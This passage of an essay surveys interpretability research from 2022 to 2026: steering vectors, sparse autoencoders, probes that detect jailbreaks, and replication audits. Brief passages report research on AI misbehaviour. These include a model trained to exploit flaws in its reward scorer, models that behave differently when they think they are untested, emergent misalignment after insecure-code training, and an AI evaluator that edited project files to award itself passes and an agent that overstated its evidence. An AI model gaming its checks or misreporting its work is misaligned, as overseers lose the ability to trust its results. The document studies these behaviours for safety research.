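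Even with this uncertainty, the case is better evidence of usefulness than the film reviews or the multiple-choice questions. The model was about to go into wide use, nobody had created the problem for an experiment, and the simpler methods had drawbacks. Fine-tuning or better data often solves such problems, as Google DeepMind points out, but it is very hard to write tests so realistic that a capable model will not recognise them. The auditors also did not need steering to work on every input, because a vector that worked only some of the time could still show whether the model would behave badly when it did not think it was being tested. A company using the same vector to keep a model safe for every customer would need far more reliability than Tan and colleagues found.

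Anthropic employees did this work, so it is not a community result. But the best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, much as in Turner's experiments with "Love" and "Hate", and the forum work probably had some influence. Academic research offered the same idea, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have had the method without the newcomers. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent far more effort on them.

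## 2022 to 2026: sparse autoencoders

The field's large investment in autoencoders goes back to a preliminary report from December 2022, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was a small AI safety company. Within ten months, an independent team and Anthropic had applied the same method to language models, and in 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scaled it up. This is the best example of early work from outside the major laboratories becoming part of their research, although the method has done poorly in later tests.

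### More features than neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their group at Anthropic had proposed in 2022 that superposition explains such neurons. A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap.

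Suppose a network has two activations but must represent three features. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a neuron that outputs max(0, *x*) turns the negative values into 0, which leaves only the first feature. But if all three are present at equal strength, they add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

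Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still only a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Bricken's team gives the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens when the neuron is off, and its average loss is 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is only 0.69. Training would therefore favour a neuron that responds to two features.

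### What the autoencoder minimises

If superposition is right, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is trained to do this by minimising the squared error of its reconstruction plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the directions' strengths. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), λ is 1, and the dictionary of directions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

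| Entries and strengths | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) × 3 and (0, 1) × 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) × 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) × 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Two of these options rebuild the activations exactly, and the penalty is smaller for the one that uses a single entry, which is the right choice if (0.6, 0.8) is one of the network's features. But the total is lowest when the autoencoder understates the feature's strength, an error researchers call shrinkage.

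The preference for few entries can also distort the dictionary. A model might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by building the S direction into its entry for "short", and the general S entry then doesn't activate on that word. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the general entry an unreliable detector of its concept.

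### Conjecture, an independent team and Anthropic

In the 1990s, neuroscientists used the same mathematics to break natural images down into sparse combinations of learned patterns, and found that these patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, mentions a 2018 precedent in work on representing sentences. In its 2022 work on superposition, Anthropic had also named dictionary learning, the general term for such methods, as one of three ways to deal with the problem.

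Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture tried an extremely simple version. They made artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest entry in the learned dictionary. They had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well without finding the true directions. To their slight surprise, it found them as long as the sparsity penalty λ stayed within an almost tenfold range. It also worked with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

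The results on a small language model were much less clear. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team needed an indirect check. They expected two dictionaries of the right size to agree even if their training started from different random parameters, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. On the language model's activations, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. The researchers suggested causes including noise, dictionaries that were too small, and the possibility that the model had no consistent features to find. They also warned that the method might take more computation than training the model.

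Conjecture's researchers published these unfinished results quickly so that others could build on them. Like Redwood's circuit, the work came from outside the large laboratories but was not a beginners' project, since the researchers were paid.

The follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), was more clearly a community result. It first appeared in September 2023, with Sharkey as last author, and researchers usually cite it under Hoagy Cunningham's name. While working on the paper, Logan Smith noticed that the Conjecture team had divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which had made good settings harder to find.

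The team scored its features automatically. A language model read texts on which a feature was strong, described the feature, and then used the description to predict how strong the feature would be on other texts. The features scored higher on average than neurons and than directions from other methods. The team could also identify the features behind a particular task more precisely than with those methods.

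Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October 2023. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, producing dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features explained a substantial part of what the layer did.

Anthropic knew about the outside work. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as similar to that of Sharkey's team, and credit the interim reports and the September paper as independent work on autoencoders. In its report, Conjecture had thanked Trenton Bricken for comments, and by June 2023 he had replicated the report's experiments on artificial data. But Anthropic also had its own reasons for using the method. Its researchers had tried to train models without superposition, which failed, and had found that standard dictionary learning overfitted.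 They preferred the autoencoder because it could handle very large datasets, and because a stronger method might recover features that the network could not use.

One of the Conjecture authors, who also supervised the September paper, later guessed that the report had saved Anthropic's programme between 0.1 and 4 months. Even four months is a small effect, and an author has little reason to underestimate it. The outsiders published the simple method first and showed that it worked on language models, but Anthropic would probably have done the same soon without them.

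### The scaling up of 2024

In April 2024, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to do more basic science on autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. That year Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and another group made a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. These collections let people without much computing power study features in fairly large models.

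Researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few entries it used. Neither measure shows whether the entries match the features a model uses. Researchers can check this in the Othello network, because the state of the board is known. A forum report from March 2024 found that autoencoders had recovered only 9 of 180 board features in that network.

### Detecting harmful requests

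In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which autoencoders could at least compete with existing methods. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever solve hard problems, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training.

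The researchers compared probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features with a baseline linear probe that used all the activations. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because those probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

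A probe's score was the probability that it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes with a single feature did much worse, even on the training data. Probes with more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests, but their scores fell more on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

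Part of the trouble was that the autoencoders had lost information. When the researchers gave a linear probe the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison disadvantaged the autoencoders in two ways. The baseline scored 0.999, so they could hardly have done better than a tie. The linear probe also benefited from what the autoencoders had revealed about the data. In an early version of the data, one autoencoder feature that separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the final comparison; otherwise the linear probe would probably have learned them too.

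Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should win the comparison, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. They did not think this result alone justified changing course, but other teams had found similar weaknesses, so they gave autoencoder research a lower priority. They wrote that autoencoders had some use but were unlikely to transform the field, and that researchers had probably invested too much in them.

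### 113 classification tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test on Gemma 2 9B, with its main parts repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The 113 tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on Google DeepMind's test, so the two studies are not fully independent.

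The researchers imagined someone who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back for this purpose. They asked whether this person would do better with autoencoder probes among the options. An extra option can lower the final score. For example, if the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the final test, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the person would choose the autoencoder probe and score 0.87 instead of 0.89.

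With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was the preferred choice in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in ways that might suit a method with meaningful features. They reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or mislabeled up to half of the training examples. Autoencoders didn't meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks whose test inputs differed systematically from the training data, ordinary probes mostly did better.

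One of these tasks was to recognise sentences that mention a living room, with test sentences in a different language from the training sentences. The autoencoder had a feature for living rooms, but the probe also used one for scientific materials. When the researchers kept only the most relevant feature, the score rose by 0.024, so irrelevant features explained part of the problem.

Other studies have reported better results for autoencoder probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. One of the favorable studies compared its autoencoder probes with ordinary probes that read only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes read the whole text too, the apparent advantage of autoencoders shrank. Baseline differences may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different data and classifiers.

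### Same data, different features

Conjecture's researchers had expected two good dictionaries to agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting parameters. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three models and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

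In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is much higher than 30%, but the model, dictionary size and matching method were all different.

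Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Switching off unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

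The unstable features were not just noise, however. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activations. For example, one dictionary might contain

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

while another contains

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The highest cosine similarity between an entry in one set and an entry in the other is 0.67, so no pair counts as the same. Yet each set can describe every point in the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues think autoencoders often learn different axes for a shared region in this way. A common feature that keeps reappearing is therefore fairly safe to study, but a rare one may be an accident of a single training run.

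### Plausible features in a random network

A feature may have a convincing description even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random parameters got broadly similar quality scores to those trained on learned models of various sizes, including scores for automatically generated feature descriptions.

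The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network gives "bank" and "river" different activations, so an autoencoder can find an entry for "bank" although the network has learned nothing about banks. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of learned concepts unless a random network scores much lower on the same test. The experiment does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

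Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour is more informative, but the autoencoder's errors can distort this test too. Suppose the real activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder rebuilds them as (2.7, 3.6) from a single feature. Removing the feature from the rebuilt activations gives (0, 0), which also discards whatever the autoencoder missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting the feature from the real activations instead, which leaves (0.3, 0.4). Even then, as with the patched directions in GPT-2 small, a change in behaviour does not prove that the unaltered model uses the feature that way.

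### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of the negative results come from tasks with a known target. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find harmful intent only if someone has thought to look for it, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and a person can browse its features for something unexpected. The question marks in Google DeepMind's data are a modest example. The researchers doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni's team could find similar faults by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

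In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and autoencoder features were among the tools they used. The fourth team, which had access to neither, failed. So features can help people learn something new about a model. But searching the training data by meaning later proved a good baseline, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder was necessary.

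OpenAI's work on misaligned models may be a better argument for the method. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In 2025 OpenAI compared autoencoder features before and after such training. One feature that had become stronger was associated with morally dubious characters, and adding or subtracting it could make the model's behaviour worse or better. A simple steering vector might have controlled the behaviour just as well, but the texts that activated the feature also suggested an explanation, that the model might be imitating a type of character.

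Sparse autoencoders can succeed in targeted uses too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that removes language-related features from representations of texts, to make relevant texts in other languages easier to find by search. But when the task was to make a model write in a chosen language, a simple steering vector scored twice as high as one from an autoencoder.

Laboratories still used autoencoders in 2026, alongside other methods. In February, Anthropic reported that it had experimented with their features as tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Google DeepMind released a second collection of autoencoders, for its Gemma 3 models, even after reducing its research on the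 method. Anthropic's method for tracing circuits also uses a closely related network that predicts the outputs of several layers instead of rebuilding its own input. These uses fit Barez and colleagues' recommendation to use autoencoders for exploration, and probes or other supervised methods when the target is already known.

### Were the variants progress?

Much of the research between 2023 and 2025 went into new kinds of autoencoder. Google DeepMind developed two of the best-known. Gated autoencoders calculate separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a minimum strength for each feature. The TopK type, which OpenAI scaled up, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries instead of penalizing strength. With (3, 4) and a limit of one entry, it would keep (0.6, 0.8) at the full strength of 5. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole group of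 inputs, so complicated inputs can use more entries than simple ones.

All of these designs reduce shrinkage, and they rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features. It is much less certain that they made autoencoders more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Barez and colleagues likewise report that better scores on reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably lead to better results elsewhere.

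Some gains had drawbacks. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than the older kind, even with the same number of active features. If two runs of the same design differ more than two designs do, a small lead for one design is weak evidence that it is better, and few comparisons have taken this into account.

Smith and colleagues found another fault in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. Some features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these often had no clear meaning. The usual interpretability score can hide such features because it averages over all features equally. Suppose 9,900 features are interpretable and each is active on one token in 10,000, while 100 are not interpretable and each is active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the features are interpretable, but a typical token activates about one interpretable feature and 50 uninterpretable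 ones. The team recommended weighting the scores by how often each feature is active, and changed the JumpReLU penalty to discourage very frequent features. The new penalty made reconstruction slightly worse, but the weighted interpretability scores stayed the same or improved.

Google DeepMind's retrospective is partly self-criticism, because Rajamanoharan had led the work on both of the company's autoencoder designs. The team had spent much of 2024 scaling and refining autoencoders before seriously comparing them with simpler methods on a practical task. It now advised researchers to do "much less" optimising of reconstruction and sparsity, and to study why autoencoders fail in practice. It thought the field's large investment in autoencoders had made most sense while there was still hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability.

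The retrospective does praise Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries within larger ones, for substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the training objective. Their developers started from a known fault and checked whether it became less common, a standard that the designs that fixed shrinkage also meet. Variants that only reconstruct activations a little better than their rivals fall short of it, and many of them probably duplicated each other's work. Beginners were not the main cause of this duplication, since the best-resourced laboratories had developed several of the leading designs and competed on the same measures.

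## 2024 to 2026: replications, audits and duplicated work

Other researchers retested the circuit for names, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders because these results had become important. These retests cannot show how the many less prominent projects would have fared, and critics who call most of the newcomers' work redundant or weak are judging those projects too.

### What a survival rate would need

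Suppose newcomers start 100 projects in a year and publish 40 of them. Other researchers retest 10 of the 40, and 8 hold up. That is 80% of the retested results but 8% of all the projects. If the 30 untested publications are also sound, 38% of the projects produced sound results. The newcomers' record can therefore look good or bad depending on which percentage is reported.

To calculate a meaningful pass rate, researchers would need a list of every project, drawn up when the projects begin, because people rarely write up what they abandon. They would then test a random sample from the list. If 30 out of 50 projects passed, the estimate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To find out whether newcomers did worse than others, they would need a second sample of projects from laboratories and universities, from the same years and on similar questions, again including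 abandoned work. With 50 projects in each group, a difference of less than about 19 points could easily be due to chance.

They would also have to fix the tests in advance, which is hard. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models, or what makes circuits in two models "the same". The circuits might do the same job, form at the same stage of training, or sit in similar layers. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. In all four sizes, heads that do this tended to form after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position varied much more. A claim that one sits in a particular layer might therefore fail a retest on another run, even though training would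 produce such heads again.

No study appears to have met all these conditions. Training programmes could supply part of the list, since they know whom they admitted and what each person set out to do. At least one has published a table of its projects, with outputs and notes on what the teams did afterwards. But programme records leave out everyone who worked alone, and they usually cover what people produced, not whether it was right. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, reported that a mentor had called some of its 2024 work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". Nobody can check this without knowing which papers the mentor had in mind. A reader of the news outlet Transformer commented that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, but gave no figures. Even a verified publication rate would not show how much of the work held up, since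 both of the conflicting papers on group operations had passed peer review.

### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Two audits from 2026 cover more than one line of work, though neither estimates a survival rate. In May, Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026) examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports one particular causal explanation. For example, one condition for patching a direction is that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway. Economists routinely state such conditions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

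They chose ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. By their coding, none included a test that could have refuted its causal claim, though three had a partial one. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were papers about how such scores can mislead.

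Lin and Liu say that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the problem is. One person did all the coding, and some of the judgements are debatable. They list circuit completeness among the assumptions researchers leave untested, and record no refuting test for Redwood's study of names. But Redwood had searched for sets of heads that would expose an incomplete circuit, found some, and reported the failure. Lin and Liu also write that Bricken's team studied features in GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer that Anthropic had trained.

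In a second check, two coders assessed 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but an abstract would not normally show whether a paper had one. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.26. The audit is good evidence that some leading papers leave important conditions unstated, but it is weak evidence of how many do, and it doesn't compare newcomers with other researchers.

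A missing statement is also a smaller fault than a false result, since stating assumptions doesn't determine whether they are right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, are more concerned with how well the claims work in practice. They argue that many features affect several behaviours at once, have inconsistent effects on similar inputs, or compete with other features that seem to cause the same behaviour. They think claims with these faults are useless for finding and repairing errors in a model. But they too argue from selected studies, so they give no rate for these faults.

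### Thirty research outputs, twenty of them by AI agents

In the other audit, *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether they apply to another model or new data. Of the 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability they tested, more than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together.

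AI agents produced 20 of the 30 outputs and people wrote the other ten, so these figures are not failure rates for human research. For ten of the AI outputs, Bai and colleagues gave an agent the question and hypothesis of an earlier study and told it to redo the work. For the other ten, the agent explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

The agents' tasks included the circuits for names, docstrings and greater-than, as well as modular addition. An agent's failure on one of these tasks does not count as a failed replication of the original study. In the task on names, the agent's circuit had a logit difference of −4.2% of the full model's, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating the published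 conclusion from its training data.

Failing at least one check is also a demanding measure. The reproducibility list has ten or eleven items, which include whether any block of code repeats another. The evaluator ran three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. If a project had a 79% chance of passing each of ten items, and the items were independent, its chance of passing them all would be

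0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09.

So 91% of projects would fail at least one check, despite passing most of them. The actual results were similar. The ten human projects passed an average of 78.9% of checks, the agents' repeats of earlier studies passed 75.0%, and their open-ended work passed 75.7%.

Some of the human projects had substantial faults. One, on removing a concept from a language model, lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks, although the paper reported results for both. Another had a notebook file that would not open. Four of the ten human projects and all 20 of the agents' projects reported no suitable measure of uncertainty for their main results.

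Most of the ten human projects came from established groups, and David Bau, whose group developed ROME, co-wrote seven of them. The projects are therefore closer to a comparison group than to a sample of newcomers.

The evaluator agreed with human judges on more than 80% of checks, but the judges were three of the study's own researchers, and each project had only one judge. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that it could award a pass. Its tests of generalisation were also easy, since they required only one successful example on a new model.

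Still, the study shows that an audit of newcomers' work would be feasible. The judges took an average of 3.35 hours to check a human project. At that speed, checking 50 projects by newcomers and 50 by established groups would take 335 hours, or a little over eight working weeks for one person. Such an audit would catch missing code and unsupported conclusions, but not a mistaken interpretation that fits all the experiments.

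### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 regions and an error rate of 5% for each, about 50 would seem to respond by chance alone.

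In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, who also led the work on unstable circuits in GPT-2 small, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They ran BERT, an older language model, with random parameters on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Other researchers have found plausible explanations of random networks using autoencoders and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm.

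The remedy is to use random networks as a control. A researcher keeps the network's design, replaces its trained parameters with random ones, applies the same method, and repeats this many times. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time on the trained network and between 58% and 64% of the time on 99 random ones. The trained network's score is higher than all 99, which would happen by luck about once in 100 tries. But it is about 9 points above a typical random network, a smaller gap than the 20 points between it and guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

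The comparison between a random network and a dead fish is imperfect, however, because the network's activations still reflect the text, and detecting this with a probe is not a statistical error. The mistake is to conclude that training put the information there or that the network uses it.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call comparison with a random network a very low bar. It would hardly have settled the dispute over group multiplication, because both accounts described real properties of trained neurons. They see non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same evidence, as the deeper problem, so they would also test an explanation against specific alternatives. For a circuit, random circuits from the same trained model are often a more useful control, since a network with random parameters cannot do a task such as choosing between two names.

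Newcomers could easily have run these controls, because a small random network takes almost no compute. The whole field, including the laboratories that scaled up autoencoders, deserves criticism for adopting the method so slowly.

### Who repeats the experiments?

Replication is starting to become organised. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post announcing plans for a dedicated team, says that nobody had made a systematic effort to verify empirical papers on AI safety. The team planned to rewrite each experiment from scratch based on the paper, check whether the results matched, and then look for missing baselines, limitations that appear only in the code, and effects confined to one family of models. If a replication failed, the team would consult the original researchers in case the mistake was its own.

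The post's author did not expect to expose much bad work, and predicted that most replications would conclude that "everything works and we found 0-2 extremely minor issues". The author compared looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because people who set out to find one will come back with a convincing story.

The team planned to favour papers that were influential, that other research depended on, and that seemed unlikely to replicate. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it could not produce a survival rate, even with dozens of replications. Favouring papers that seemed unlikely to replicate would make the field look worse than it is, and favouring influential ones would leave out most beginners' projects.

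Readers of the post doubted that the work was necessary. One asked for a recent paper whose early replication would have saved much effort, and suggested that important findings attract scrutiny anyway. The author's example was an old Redwood project on adversarial training, whose researchers had themselves admitted that parts of their first account were misleading. Sparse autoencoders would be a better example from interpretability, but repeating the 2023 experiments would have confirmed their results. An early comparison with simple probes could have saved effort, so a replication team is more useful if it tests baselines as well as repeating results.

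Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention as a central source of open replications, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. It encountered incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers. The results it has highlighted concern newer models. For example, it found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5. These highlighted results do not test the circuits, steering vectors or autoencoders of 2022 to 2024, so they cannot show how much of that work lasted.

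### Forum posts and peer review

Work appears on forums much faster than at conferences. A participant in the forum discussion *Where are the AI safety replications* describes spending three hours repeating parts of a paper on subliminal learning the day it came out. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data. The same person then helped MATS scholars attempt the replication at a workshop. But the result went onto Twitter, where a later reader of the paper might never find it.

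Corrections on forums can also stay attached to the original claim, while a conference paper usually has no place for a comment made a year later. Redwood's researchers explained in the comments on their own work why they had overestimated what causal scrubbing scores meant, and a newcomer posted a different interpretation of Casper's second network where Casper could judge it.

Nobody on a forum has to read a post carefully. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* expresses doubt that outsiders will examine most work closely enough, or that authors can reasonably answer every criticism of dozens of old papers. Obscure posts may get none of the expert attention that prominent ones receive, so forum discussion is a poor safeguard for the projects about which least is known.

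Conference reviewers read submissions but seldom check the code. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and that reviewers often lack the time to run code. When the AI evaluator could not run code, its agreement with human experts fell to about 45%. Barez and colleagues colour the citations in their survey to distinguish peer-reviewed work from the rest, but warn against assuming that the rest is worse, since some of it has had thorough internal review.

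The best results often appeared both as forum posts and as peer-reviewed papers. Nanda's forum post on Othello gave others the idea sooner, and the later paper gave them more reason to believe it. Nanda had already pointed out the weakest evidence in the post, so reviewers don't deserve all the credit.

Lan and colleagues want to keep the speed of forum discussion without losing criticism in old threads. They propose a shared platform where people could add replications, negative results, partial results and objections at any time after a paper appears. Discussion there would gradually produce guidelines, such as testing a steering vector on varied inputs. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, the early scores for automated circuit discovery depended on answer keys that Miller and colleagues later corrected, and readers could use the record to see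 which comparisons to revisit.

They present this as an addition to peer review and do not want the guidelines to become a checklist that proves a study correct. It is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless people took part. Getting people to take part is a serious difficulty because checking someone else's work earns little credit. A platform makes existing criticism easier to find, but somebody still has to pay people to write criticism they otherwise wouldn't.

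### When is a repeated project wasted?

Critics who call the research redundant group useful replications with wasteful duplication. A replication is useful if it could change what people believe and they can find the result. Effort is wasted when researchers repeat work because they did not know about it, or produce another example of something already well established.

Simple arithmetic shows why the value of repetition falls. Suppose a new finding has a 50% chance of being true. A replication will succeed 90% of the time if the finding is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After one success, the chance that the finding is true is

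(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

A second successful replication raises it to 95% and a third to 99%. The first therefore adds 32 percentage points, the second 13 and the third only 4.

This assumes that each replication can fail for its own reasons. If everyone repeats the same misleading experiment, the later successes may add nothing, and the figure stays at about 82%. A team that changes the method, the model or the kind of evidence usually contributes more than one that repeats an experiment exactly. By this standard, the MIT study that confirmed the Clock and then found the Pizza was very useful, as was the near-simultaneous work on autoencoders by Cunningham's team and Anthropic, who reached similar conclusions with different models. A tenth hand-made circuit for a simple task in GPT-2 small, tested only with the usual ablations, would add much less.

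An unoriginal project can still teach a beginner how to do research, as the REMIX exercises did. But it wastes other people's time if they read it as a new discovery, and money if a funder pays for it as one. Researchers could avoid this by labelling such projects as replications and recording the results in one place, even if they only confirm the earlier work.

Nobody has counted how many of the newcomers' projects were duplicates, and a count would be difficult because two projects with the same title may differ in the one respect that matters. Much of their work in 2023 was plausibly redundant, since many people were choosing from the same lists of problems and using the same tools. But the largest documented case of duplicated effort is the competition between autoencoder designs, in which the big laboratories played a leading part.

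### Were newcomers less careful?

Lan and colleagues write that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks that the wider community lacks. This is likely, since laboratory employees have experienced colleagues to consult. But Lan and colleagues offer two papers as examples and no comparison, and one of those papers, the conference paper on modular addition, grew out of work Nanda did as an independent researcher.

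The circuit studies give the critics some support. The work on docstrings and greater-than did not include Redwood's search for damaging sets of heads, though Hanna's team added a good test of its own. But in the dispute over group operations, a mostly independent team set a higher standard than its predecessors by giving explanations it could check by proof.

Established groups had many of the same faults. Lin and Liu rated papers on whether they stated their assumptions, whether they tested them and whether they relied on a score instead, and gave Anthropic's two autoencoder papers the least favourable rating on all three. Bai's team found that code was missing from a leading academic group's work. Casper's complaints in 2023 were also mainly about papers from large laboratories.

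There is no good evidence that the newcomers' best-known work was less rigorous than comparable work by established researchers. The typical beginner's project may well have been less rigorous. Unread weekend hackathon entries have had none of the scrutiny that improved the Othello result, and the audits so far have not included any of them.

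## Whether a few successes justify many beginners' projects

Funding all the newcomers' projects may have been right even if most of them failed. Venture capitalists similarly expect most start-ups to fail and hope that one great success will cover the losses. Karnofsky (2016) applied the same reasoning to charity in *Hits-based giving*.

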